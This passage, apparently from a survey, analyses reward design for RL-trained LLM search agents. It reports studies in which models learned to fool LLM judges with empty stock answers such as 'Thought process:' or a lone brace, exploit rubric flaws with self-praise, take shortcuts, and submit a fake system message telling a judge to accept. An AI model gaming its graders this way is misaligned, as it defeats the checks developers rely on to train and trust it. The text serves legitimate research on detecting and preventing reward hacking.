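To see whether this matters for training, Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent with GRPO on the live web, once with F1 as the reward and once with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite costs a fifth as much as Gemini-2.5-Flash, which graded the tests. They kept everything else the same and ran each version three times. Over 320 training steps, the agents trained on verdicts did much better on the test questions than those trained on F1.

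The paper shows this gain only as learning curves, but its other results give a rough upper limit. The F1-trained agent answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly, and the final agent answered 71.1%. Letting the agent recover from malformed tool calls during the test accounts for 1.2 points of the difference. The other 8.5 points come from the judge, a different training algorithm, and harder and cleaner training questions. Since each of the later changes also seemed to help, the judge should have contributed less than 8.5 points.

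The test somewhat favours the verdict-trained agents, because the judges used in training and testing are both Gemini models. The agents might have learned what Gemini models accept as well as how to find answers. But when Wan and colleagues trained an agent on verdicts from GPT-5-Nano, an OpenAI model, it did about as well under the Gemini test judge. The gain should have shrunk if it had come mainly from quirks of the Gemini family, so that explanation is less likely.

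They also tried adding a small format reward for wrong answers, and it made almost no difference. So a judge can apparently replace both the F1 and format parts of the usual reward, at least for an instruction-tuned 7B model that already produces well-formed answers fairly often.

### Why high agreement is not enough

The strongest argument for the cheaper judge is that it agreed with the more expensive one 97.62% of the time. Wan and colleagues sorted the 28 disagreements by type and found that the cheaper judge had wrongly rejected 11 answers and wrongly accepted 4.

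Only wrongly accepted answers matter for exploitation, because an agent gains nothing from a judge that is too strict. The cheap judge wrongly accepted only four answers, roughly 1% of the wrong ones if about a third of all answers were wrong. This count excludes errors that both judges made, and the two models may well share some, since they come from one family and were probably trained on similar data.

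There is a more basic problem, which would remain even if the expensive judge never made a mistake. Agreement is an average over the answers in the sample, and training changes which answers the agent gives. Suppose a judge errs on 2% of ordinary answers but accepts 90% of answers that consist of a stock phrase with no content. If one answer in a thousand is such a phrase, the judge's total error rate is

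0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.021,

so it agrees with the truth 97.9% of the time. Now suppose training makes the phrase more common, because it earns a reward almost every time. Once half of all answers consist of it, the error rate is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.46,

and agreement has dropped to 54%. The judge hasn't changed at all. A validation set from before training gives almost no warning of this, since the phrase adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate there.

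### Empty answers that judges accept

In at least one case, a model learned to fool an LLM judge with stock phrases. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run on reasoning problems, without search, in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and eventually the model wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. Zhao and colleagues call this a collapse, but it counts as reward exploitation in the sense used here because the reward stayed high while the answers became worthless.

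They then submitted ten such strings, some of them single punctuation marks, as answers to questions from five datasets. Four cover mathematics or general reasoning. The fifth, a mixture of factual and commonsense questions, is the closest to the questions search agents answer. Human agreement in the table is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when a judge and a human always agree.

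| Judge | Agreement with humans | Empty answers accepted, factual questions | Empty answers accepted, all five datasets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 66.2% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 51.4% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 9.0% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 10.4% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans better than the 7B version did, but it accepted five times as many empty answers, such as a lone colon. The agreement figures don't measure this weakness because they come from ordinary responses, which are hardly ever empty. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. Doing both lowered the 72B judge's acceptance rate for empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

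Two other remedies worked better. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference. This reduced the 72B judge's acceptance of empty answers to factual questions from 51.4% to 4.9%, but it still accepted 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. They also trained a judge, Master-RM, on 160,000 graded responses plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. It accepted almost none of the ten strings. An earlier judge trained on just the 160,000 responses accepted only 1.1%, so most of the improvement over general-purpose models comes from training for the task, and the extra sentences mainly reduce the remaining false acceptances.

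A search agent could easily carry out such an attack, because its judge also receives a question, a reference and a short answer. But the agent would first have to find, by chance, a string that its judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues did not test Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and we don't know whether it would accept "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

### Which flaws does training find?

A judge can have many flaws that a given model never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaws a model would exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems without a search tool, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. They looked at 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers, including a single opening brace, the word "True", and a fake system message telling the judge to accept.

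GRPO can reinforce such a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates by the number of responses in a training step and called the result exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

If 2% of the 256 responses in each step contain a pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about 3.1 responses per step earn a reward with that pattern (256 × 0.02 × 0.6).

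The untrained model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a run of 300 steps would contain about eight exploits, even if the judge accepted them all. The patterns that did take over had first appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. So that they could study the patterns, Lyu and colleagues planted them by briefly fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. They trained 33 such models against seven judges, and 12 learned to exploit their judge. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only 6. None of the three runs without planted patterns led to exploitation.

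These results help explain why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version fine-tuned for grading. On the model's ordinary answers, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) from 0.933 to 0.979. But it also raised how often the judge accepted a lone brace, from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

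Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. When most attempts in a group fail, an accepted exploit gets a large advantage, which in this experiment was about 2.6 times as large as on the easy problems. Search agents are often trained on hard questions too. Wan and colleagues kept only questions that their agent got right at most half the time, and for one of their two sources at most 10% of the time, so any exploit their judge accepted would have had a strong effect on training. They report none, which is mildly reassuring, but scores from a test judge in the same model family as the training judge wouldn't necessarily have revealed one.

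It's unclear how much the planted patterns resemble what happens in practice. Zhao and colleagues ran into the problem in a training run they hadn't designed to produce it, so planting isn't always necessary. Newer judges also reject most of the known strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of them at all, including "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems. Yet Qwen3.6-35B, from the same family and also released in 2026, accepted the lone brace on 84.7%. Developers can block a known string with a rule, but when Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken over in two earlier runs, another took over, 10 and 20 steps later than the first had in those runs.

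### Rubrics for longer answers

A judge can use a reference answer to check a short answer, such as a birthplace, but not a ten-paragraph report. For long answers, developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria specific to the question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This gives the search agent more to exploit, because the judge decides on each criterion separately and good reports can meet the criteria in many ways.

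Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge with a known flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B, without search, on instruction following and health questions. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had one irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the two diverged.

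The model learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between step 68 and step 478. Two of these six exploits began after step 320, the point at which Wan and colleagues ended their own runs, though steps in such different set-ups are only loosely comparable.

On HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without any of the bonuses raised this to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonuses for certain words and for blessings led to scores of 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model's. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, only self-praise led to reward hacking here, although the model improved less with each of the other two bonuses than with none. Because Wang and colleagues added these flaws themselves, the experiment shows how flaws of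 this size affect training, but not how common they are.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used judges with only their natural flaws. They trained a 7B model, again without search, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies re-graded the answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

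| Training judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while with the stronger judge they kept improving. This share could rise simply because the model runs out of real improvements to make, but that would not explain the falling scores. In medicine, with the weaker judge, the share rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

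Even the stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that didn't preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A search agent that gives short answers has less room to exploit such gaps, because the reference answer specifies what a correct answer must contain.

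### Second judges, human checks and changing rubrics

One safeguard is to test with a different judge from the one used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between the two scores as the sign of exploitation. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount doesn't affect the growth of the gap. The method misses exploitation of flaws that both judges share.

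For short answers, F1 can serve as a second scorer and takes almost no compute. It makes many mistakes, but they differ from a judge's. For example, the answer "Thought process:" scores zero against "McComb, Mississippi" because the two share no words. If the judge's score rises while F1 stays flat, someone should read the answers.

Human readers can catch exploits that both the LLM judge and F1 miss, but only if they read the answers that contain them. Wan and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 of the judge's verdicts and found strong agreement with the judge. But if an exploit occurs in 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Reading the answers that the judge accepted but F1 scored at zero would find empty answers more efficiently.

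*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8B search agent to write long answers with citations, and changes the reward during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each question from search results, so the criteria don't depend only on its memory. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's latest answers and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information the rubric had missed, and others penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers. The training program discards any added criteria that give all answers to a question the same score, and keeps those whose scores vary most.

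This lets the reward respond to an exploit while the agent is still learning it. It works best early, when only some answers use the exploit. If every answer in a group copies its sources, the criterion against copying gives them all the same score. The program then drops that criterion, which GRPO could not have learned from anyway.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with individual gains ranging from 6.4 to 16.0 points. Humans wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, so the agent was not just meeting criteria that GPT-4.1 had written. The gains reflect the whole training stage, including separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so we can't tell from them how much exploitation the changing rubrics prevented.

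## Does a correct answer show that the agent searched well?

A correct answer is only weak evidence of good searching. An outcome reward depends on the answer alone, so it is the same whether the agent found the answer, remembered it, guessed it, or checked only some of the question's conditions.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, give an example of an agent that skipped most of the conditions. The question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. It continues by way of a hospital, a city that was once a country's capital, a bus station and a highway to a scenic road beside an international river, and asks who took over that road in the early 1970s. An agent with 30 billion parameters, trained on outcome reward alone, recognised the road from the last few clues and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". It never worked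 out which city the question meant. Its reasoning considers Ottawa and St. Paul, and its final response leaves the city out. (The city is Kingston, Ontario.)

The shortcut did no harm here because the last clues fitted only one road. But all the model's tokens in a correct rollout share the same positive advantage, so training also reinforces stopping early. That habit could lead to a wrong answer on another question, where the last clues may fit several candidates.

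### Correct answers without the documents

Researchers can't usually tell whether a correct answer came from the search or from memory. Many search agents train on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and gaps in that copy make it possible to estimate how often the search can't have been responsible. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the copy was missing 295,331 of the documents that HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue list as support for their answers. Of the 9,000 training questions they drew from the three datasets, 3,321 (37%) lacked supporting evidence.

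An 8-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained with the Search-R1 recipe answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. If an agent failed every attempt at these questions, they would not harm training, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all score zero.

| Result of the eight attempts | Questions | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|
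| None correct | 1,624 | none |
| Some correct | 866 | favours the correct rollouts |
| All correct | 831 | none |

The 866 questions with mixed results make up about 10% of the training set. If two of the eight attempts at such a question are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7. The update makes the queries in those two attempts more probable, although they can't have retrieved the missing documents. The three other training methods that Zhao and colleagues tried produced between 698 and 890 groups of attempts with mixed results.

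Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of these correct answers came from parametric memory. That is plausible, since a DeepSeek model in *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) matched the reference answer on 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieving anything. Luck probably contributed too. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA include questions with only two possible answers, such as which of two films came out first, and guessing at random eight times gives a mixture of right and wrong answers 99% of the time. In other cases, the search may have helped by finding the answer in a passage that the dataset doesn't list. The 866 groups are therefore not all examples of undeserved credit. However, an agent can also remember or guess the answers to the other 5,679 questions, and the missing-document test can't detect when it does.

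DeepResearcher filters out questions that the model can answer without searching, which would remove most of these cases but would not detect missing documents.

Rewarding guesses also affects what an agent does when it has no evidence. Since exact match scores a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know", even a small chance of guessing right makes guessing the better choice. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested a 7B model on held-out questions after deleting the evidence for them. Before reinforcement learning, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of Search-R1 training, that share dropped to 3–14%, depending on the random seed. But declining was a poor indicator of missing evidence, because the models in *EchoSpec* declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was gone than when it was there.

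### Repairing the corpus

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the 2018 copy and trained agents on both the original and repaired versions. They also trained agents on just the 5,679 questions whose documents were already in the original. The table gives average EM (in percent) over five test sets. All agents searched the repaired corpus during testing. Search-R1 uses a plain outcome reward, and the other three methods add credit for individual steps.

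| Method | Original corpus, all questions | Answerable questions only | Repaired corpus, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 45.8 and 46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8 and 46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8 and 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0 and 44.9 | 44.6 |

The middle column has two scores because Zhao and colleagues trained one agent with each corpus. (Their tables disagree about which score belongs to which corpus, but the two never differ by more than 1.03 points.)

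Training on the repaired corpus raised EM by 2 to 6 points. Simply leaving out the unanswerable questions (middle column) raised scores by 1.4 to 4.2 points, even though it removed more than a third of the training data. This suggests that those questions were harmful, although the agents may instead have benefited from the shorter training, since long runs often get worse towards the end. Supplying the missing documents, so that the agents could learn from all 9,000 questions, added another 3.4 to 3.7 points for Search-R1 but almost nothing for Tree-GRPO.

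The gain was smaller when Zhao and colleagues tested the agents on the original corpus. Training on the repaired version still added 4.1 points for IGPO and 3.7 for Search-R1, but only 0.9 for GiGPO, and Tree-GRPO did very slightly worse.

Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the corpus matters more than the training method. On the repaired corpus, the best and worst methods were 4.9 points apart, more than GiGPO or Tree-GRPO gained from the repair. The original corpus hid the differences between methods. When the researchers both trained and tested on it, all four methods scored within 1.1 points of one another, and Search-R1 dropped from first place to third.

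The corpus also affects test scores directly. The Search-R1 agent trained on the repaired corpus scored 49.5% when it searched that corpus and 39.9% when it searched the original. About 60% of the difference came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its score rose from 46.0% to 70.6%. Published results for agents that search the 2018 copy therefore probably understate what those agents can do with complete documents. But the repaired corpus may be a little too easy, because every document that Zhao and colleagues added supports some question in these three datasets.

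### Skipped, repeated and malformed searches

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for bad searching directly in the rollouts instead of inferring it from missing documents. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with EM as the reward, and examined the models' behaviour on seven test sets. They called a rollout deficient if the agent didn't search, repeated a query, or sent an invalid query, such as one with a broken tag or only punctuation. They counted retrieval as successful if a reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text.

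| | 3B, deficient | 3B, other | 7B, deficient | 7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful retrieval | 43.2% | 64.5% | 37.4% | 67.9% |
| Exact match | 19.8% | 52.0% | 17.4% | 56.9% |

These gaps are large, but they don't show that deficient searches caused the wrong answers. An agent that doesn't search can't retrieve anything, so part of the gap in retrieval follows from the definition. Difficult questions may also cause both, since an agent that can't find something is more likely to repeat a query and to answer wrongly.

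An invented example shows how much difficulty alone could explain. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The agent answers 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly, however it searches, but its rollouts are deficient on 10% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. Four fifths of the deficient rollouts then belong to hard questions, and their accuracy is

(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.2) / 0.25 = 28%.

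The other rollouts are correct 44% of the time, so the gap is 16 points even though searching badly doesn't affect the answers in this example. Comparing deficient and normal rollouts for the same question would remove much of this problem.

The EM figures should be treated with some caution too. About 23% of the 3B agent's rollouts were deficient, so the two EM rates in the table imply an overall rate of 44.5%, but Wang and colleagues report 36.0%. The retrieval figures are consistent. About 67% of the 3B agent's failed retrievals and 80% of the 7B agent's involved none of the three deficiencies. In those cases the agent sent valid, distinct queries that didn't find the answer.

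Changing the training gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues' method, DeSA, trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if a reference answer occurs in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent answers. Unlike EM, this reward gives no credit for an answer from memory. The second stage uses ordinary EM. The results below are for the 3B model.

| Training | Deficient rollouts | Successful retrieval | Exact match |
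|---|---|---|---|
| EM only | 23.36% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the retrieval stage | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after the EM stage | 6.96% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

The EM stage cut the share of deficient rollouts by another half, even though EM doesn't reward searching directly. So an outcome reward doesn't necessarily teach an agent to search badly. The effect may depend on the agent's starting habits, because an agent that already searches well gets more of its correct answers from searching, and EM then reinforces those searches.

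DeSA raised average EM across the seven test sets, weighted equally, from 33.6% to 36.3% for the 3B model and from 39.6% to 41.8% for the 7B model. The 3B model's largest gain was on Bamboogle, from 23.2% to 34.7%, but that set has only 125 questions, so the gain is about 14 answers. On Natural Questions, the 3B model did slightly worse than with EM alone.

Wang and colleagues also tried to suppress the deficient behaviour by subtracting 0.2 from the first-stage reward of any rollout that showed it. After that stage, 5.09% of rollouts were deficient, compared with 14.6% without the penalty. Yet the finished agent averaged 0.347, 1.6 points lower than standard DeSA. If deficient searches were the main reason for wrong answers, the penalty should have raised the score. They seem more likely to be partly a symptom of the agent failing to identify where to look, though the penalty may also have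 discouraged useful attempts. Rewarding retrieval and EM together in a single stage gave 0.350, about halfway between EM alone and DeSA.

### A retrieval reward has its own loopholes

The retrieval reward only checks whether the reference answer appears in the retrieved text. If that answer is "yes" or "1941", an irrelevant passage can easily contain it. An agent that retrieves more text also has more chances of a match. Even a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi may not say that Britney Spears was born there.

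When Wang and colleagues extended the first stage, EM peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while the retrieval reward kept rising. They interpret this as the model exploiting the reward at the expense of correct answers. The curves fit that interpretation, but the agent's searches could also be improving while its answers get worse, because answers don't affect the reward in this stage. Deciding between the two would require checking whether the retrieved passages support the answer or merely contain the answer string.

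Wang and colleagues switch to the second stage just before EM starts to fall. When they switched later, the agent needed much more training to recover, and training was less stable.

### Does training improve the queries?

DeSA's retrieval measure covers whole rollouts, so an agent can raise its score by searching more often. Zhao and colleagues tested individual queries. They ran their trained agents on 2,000 questions with known supporting documents. At each search, they also gave the untrained model the same question and search history and asked it to write the next query. They compared the two queries on recall (the share of supporting documents retrieved) and overlap (the share of retrieved documents that an earlier search had already returned).

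The trained agents came from four methods. Search-R1 rewards only the answer. The other three try to work out which steps deserved credit.

GiGPO compares steps from different rollouts that reached nearly the same situation. It credits each step with the final reward, discounted once for every later step, so it favours short routes to the answer. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a step followed by one more before a correct answer would earn 0.9, and a step followed by three more would earn 0.73.

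IGPO rewards a search for making the correct answer more probable according to the model itself:

reward = log(probability after the search) − log(probability before it).

If the retrieved passages raise the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the reward for the search is log 4, or about 1.39, even if the agent then gives a wrong answer. Tree-GRPO starts several continuations from the same point in a rollout and compares their final rewards.

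| Method | Recall per query, untrained → trained | Overlap, untrained → trained | Searches per question | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.73% → 37.23% | 7.87% → 4.20% | 2.00 | 63.98% |
| GiGPO | 40.00% → 49.58% | 7.64% → 10.48% | 1.67 | 63.50% |
| IGPO | 43.62% → 43.09% | 36.02% → 40.15% | 3.00 | 66.08% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.55% → 39.76% | 8.66% → 26.51% | 2.05 | 59.50% |

Search-R1's queries retrieved a smaller share of the supporting documents than the untrained model's queries did at the same points, so its better answers didn't come from finding more with each query. It may instead have learned when to stop searching, how to read the passages, or how to write its answer in the expected form.

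However, the drop in recall may not mean that the agent found less useful information. Search-R1's queries also returned fewer documents the agent had already seen. If recall counts supporting documents that an earlier search found, an agent that looks for something new will score lower than one that finds the same document twice. The untrained model also had an easier task in one respect, because its prompt asked for a query and it didn't have to decide whether to search again.

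Only GiGPO clearly improved recall, and it also searched least. Its agents were right about as often as Search-R1's, so its better queries may have done little more than make up for fewer searches. IGPO's agent searched three times per question, but it had already seen 40% of the documents it retrieved. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to IGPO rewarding searches for information. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, these rewards dominate the update and push the agent to search more.

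### Do rewards for individual steps beat an outcome reward?

If outcome rewards often credit the wrong steps, a reward for each step should help. Zhao and colleagues compared the four methods in five settings that differed in the starting model and the format for search calls. The Qwen models had learned the Hermes format in earlier training. The tag format is similar to that of the original Search-R1. Scores are average EM on the five test sets, in percent.

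| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |
| Mean of the five | 44.4 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |

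The plain outcome reward had the best average in three of the five settings, but its lead was less than a point in two of them. GiGPO beat it in the remaining two, by 3.0 and 1.6 points. Over all five, Search-R1 and GiGPO are practically tied. These results show that crediting individual steps doesn't reliably help, but not that it hurts.

IGPO depends most on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format, it nearly matched Search-R1. With the 7B base model, it scored 29.7%, and the agent ended up searching exactly once per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's estimate of the correct answer's probability may be too noisy to serve as a reward.

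The format of the search calls mattered more than most differences between rewards. With the same outcome reward, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher with the Hermes format than with tags. Studies that compare a new reward with published scores may therefore be measuring the effect of the format rather than the reward.

Counting searches isn't a good way to judge an agent either. When Zhao and colleagues raised the search limit from 4 to 32 in training and testing, the Search-R1 agent went from 1.7 searches per question to 5.4, but its average EM fell from 49.5% to 43.3%. Questions from these datasets rarely need more than a few searches, so this is weak evidence about tasks that need dozens. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test DeSA, whose retrieval reward covers the whole rollout rather than dividing credit between steps.

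### Rewarding evidence for every condition

Zhang and colleagues worked with harder questions, on which agents make dozens of tool calls. Their method, citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), addresses the shortcut in the scenic road example by rewarding an agent for documenting each condition in the question.

Before training, a language model splits every question into simple statements, with placeholders for the things the agent has to identify. One statement for the road question might be "Hospital E1 took over the site of a former religious college in city E2". After each rollout, a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks whether the agent's final response names what each placeholder stands for. A statement is kept only if the response does this for every placeholder in it.

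The judge then checks whether the web pages cited in the response support the statement with those names filled in. It considers at most 20 pages, so an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it has opened. Finally, a program connects statements that share a name and keeps only those that connect to the final answer, directly or through other statements. An agent therefore gets no credit for a well-documented hospital that has nothing to do with the road.

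The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks. If a question has ten statements, and the response names everything in eight of them, the cited pages support six, and five are connected to the answer, then the rubric reward is 0.5. The agent receives it only if its answer is correct:

R = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (rubric reward / highest rubric reward in the group),

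where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the best-documented rollout in the group has a rubric reward of 0.8, the one in the example earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.89. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent documents it. When all rollouts in a group are correct, a plain outcome reward gives no learning signal, but this one still favours the rollouts with more evidence.

Zhang and colleagues first trained two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, to imitate 832 rollouts from a stronger model. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on 2,234 synthetic questions, using either the outcome reward alone or the combined reward. Rollouts in this second stage could be up to 64,000 tokens long. The table shows mean accuracy on four benchmarks of difficult web research: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA.

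| Training | 4B, 64k tokens | 4B, 128k tokens | 30B, 64k tokens | 30B, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Then outcome reward | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Then outcome reward and CaRR | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

The outcome reward clearly improved scores at the length limit used in training. But when the limit was doubled, agents trained on that reward scored slightly worse than agents trained only by imitation. The outcome-trained agents had become better at finishing within the original limit and gained little from a longer one. The combined reward improved scores at both limits. Both rewards gave overlong rollouts a score of zero, so that rule alone can't explain why only the outcome-trained agents failed to benefit from the longer limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, and the outcome-trained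 agents in their runs did make fewer and fewer tool calls late in training.

In a set of BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents solved within 64,000 tokens, each question had 10.1 statements on average. The imitation-only agent documented and connected 4.5 of them, the outcome-trained agent 4.0, and the agent trained with CaRR 5.2. Outcome training therefore slightly reduced the evidence behind the correct answers, and even the agent trained with CaRR documented and connected only about half of the statements.

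Two details of the reward affected accuracy. Without the check for connections, the 4B agent's mean accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 36.6% to 31.9%, because the agent learned to name things that fitted single statements but were unrelated to its answer. When wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward, accuracy fell to 27.1%, lower than with imitation alone. A well-documented wrong answer then gets a positive advantage in a group with few correct rollouts. *QuarkMedSearch* similarly reports that its format reward worked better when only correct answers could earn it.

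To check the judge, Zhang and colleagues reviewed its decisions on ten rollouts by hand. The judge was correct on 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the statements. But these rollouts came from the model trained only by imitation, so the check doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on responses from an agent trained against it.

One rollout that Zhang and colleagues present as fully solved suggests that an agent trained with CaRR can still be careless. The BrowseComp question describes a spy who was first arrested in Europe and later blew his cover to a group of foreign officers in Asia. It asks for the nationality of a journalist whom the spy's wife had helped. The CaRR agent correctly answers "Australian", while the outcome-trained agent picks the wrong journalist and answers "American". But for the incident in Asia, the CaRR agent cites a page about the spy running into an old acquaintance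 in Shanghai. It mentions in its reasoning that the page doesn't match the question, but cites it anyway. Its response also dates the Shanghai incident to 1930 and the European arrest to 1935, the reverse of the order in the question.

CaRR also depends on questions made up of many checkable conditions, so it suits synthetic puzzles better than open-ended requests. Even so, agents trained with it scored 2.7 points out of 100 higher than outcome-trained agents on a benchmark of research reports, at both model sizes.

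### Does the written reasoning follow the evidence?

An agent can retrieve the right passage and still answer without visibly using it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness of agents' written reasoning, meaning whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. For the scores in the table, an LLM judge rated the use of retrieved text, and a program checked whether the answer occurs in the last piece of reasoning. All the agents have 7 billion parameters, and the questions come from HotpotQA.

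| Agent | EM | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Last reasoning contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The four agents' EM scores lie within 3 points of one another, but their reasoning differs widely. The two versions of Search-R1 are almost equally accurate, yet the one with the format reward makes visible use of the retrieved text less than half as often as the other. Xu and colleagues read its rollouts and found that its reasoning often ignored the passages and just restated what it was looking for. In one example, it writes that it needs to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately gives the correct answer, Wilhelm Röntgen.

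That doesn't prove that the agent ignored the evidence, because a language model can copy a name from a retrieved passage without first writing about it. A low score means that a reader can't follow how the agent got from the passage to the answer, which makes the answer harder to check, but it is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. For example, DeSA's training rewards retrieval directly, and its 3B agent retrieved the answer more often than an agent trained on EM alone, yet DeSA agents have the lowest scores for using retrieved text in their reasoning.

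Xu and colleagues then made faithfulness part of the reward. They trained a 14B model to imitate the LLM judge's ratings of how well the reasoning uses the retrieved text, and added 0.05 times this model's score to Search-R1's EM reward. Average EM on seven test sets rose from 0.431 to 0.447, and the share of reasoning that used the retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. Three repeat runs with different seeds gave EM scores between 0.442 and 0.446, so the improvement is probably not just luck.

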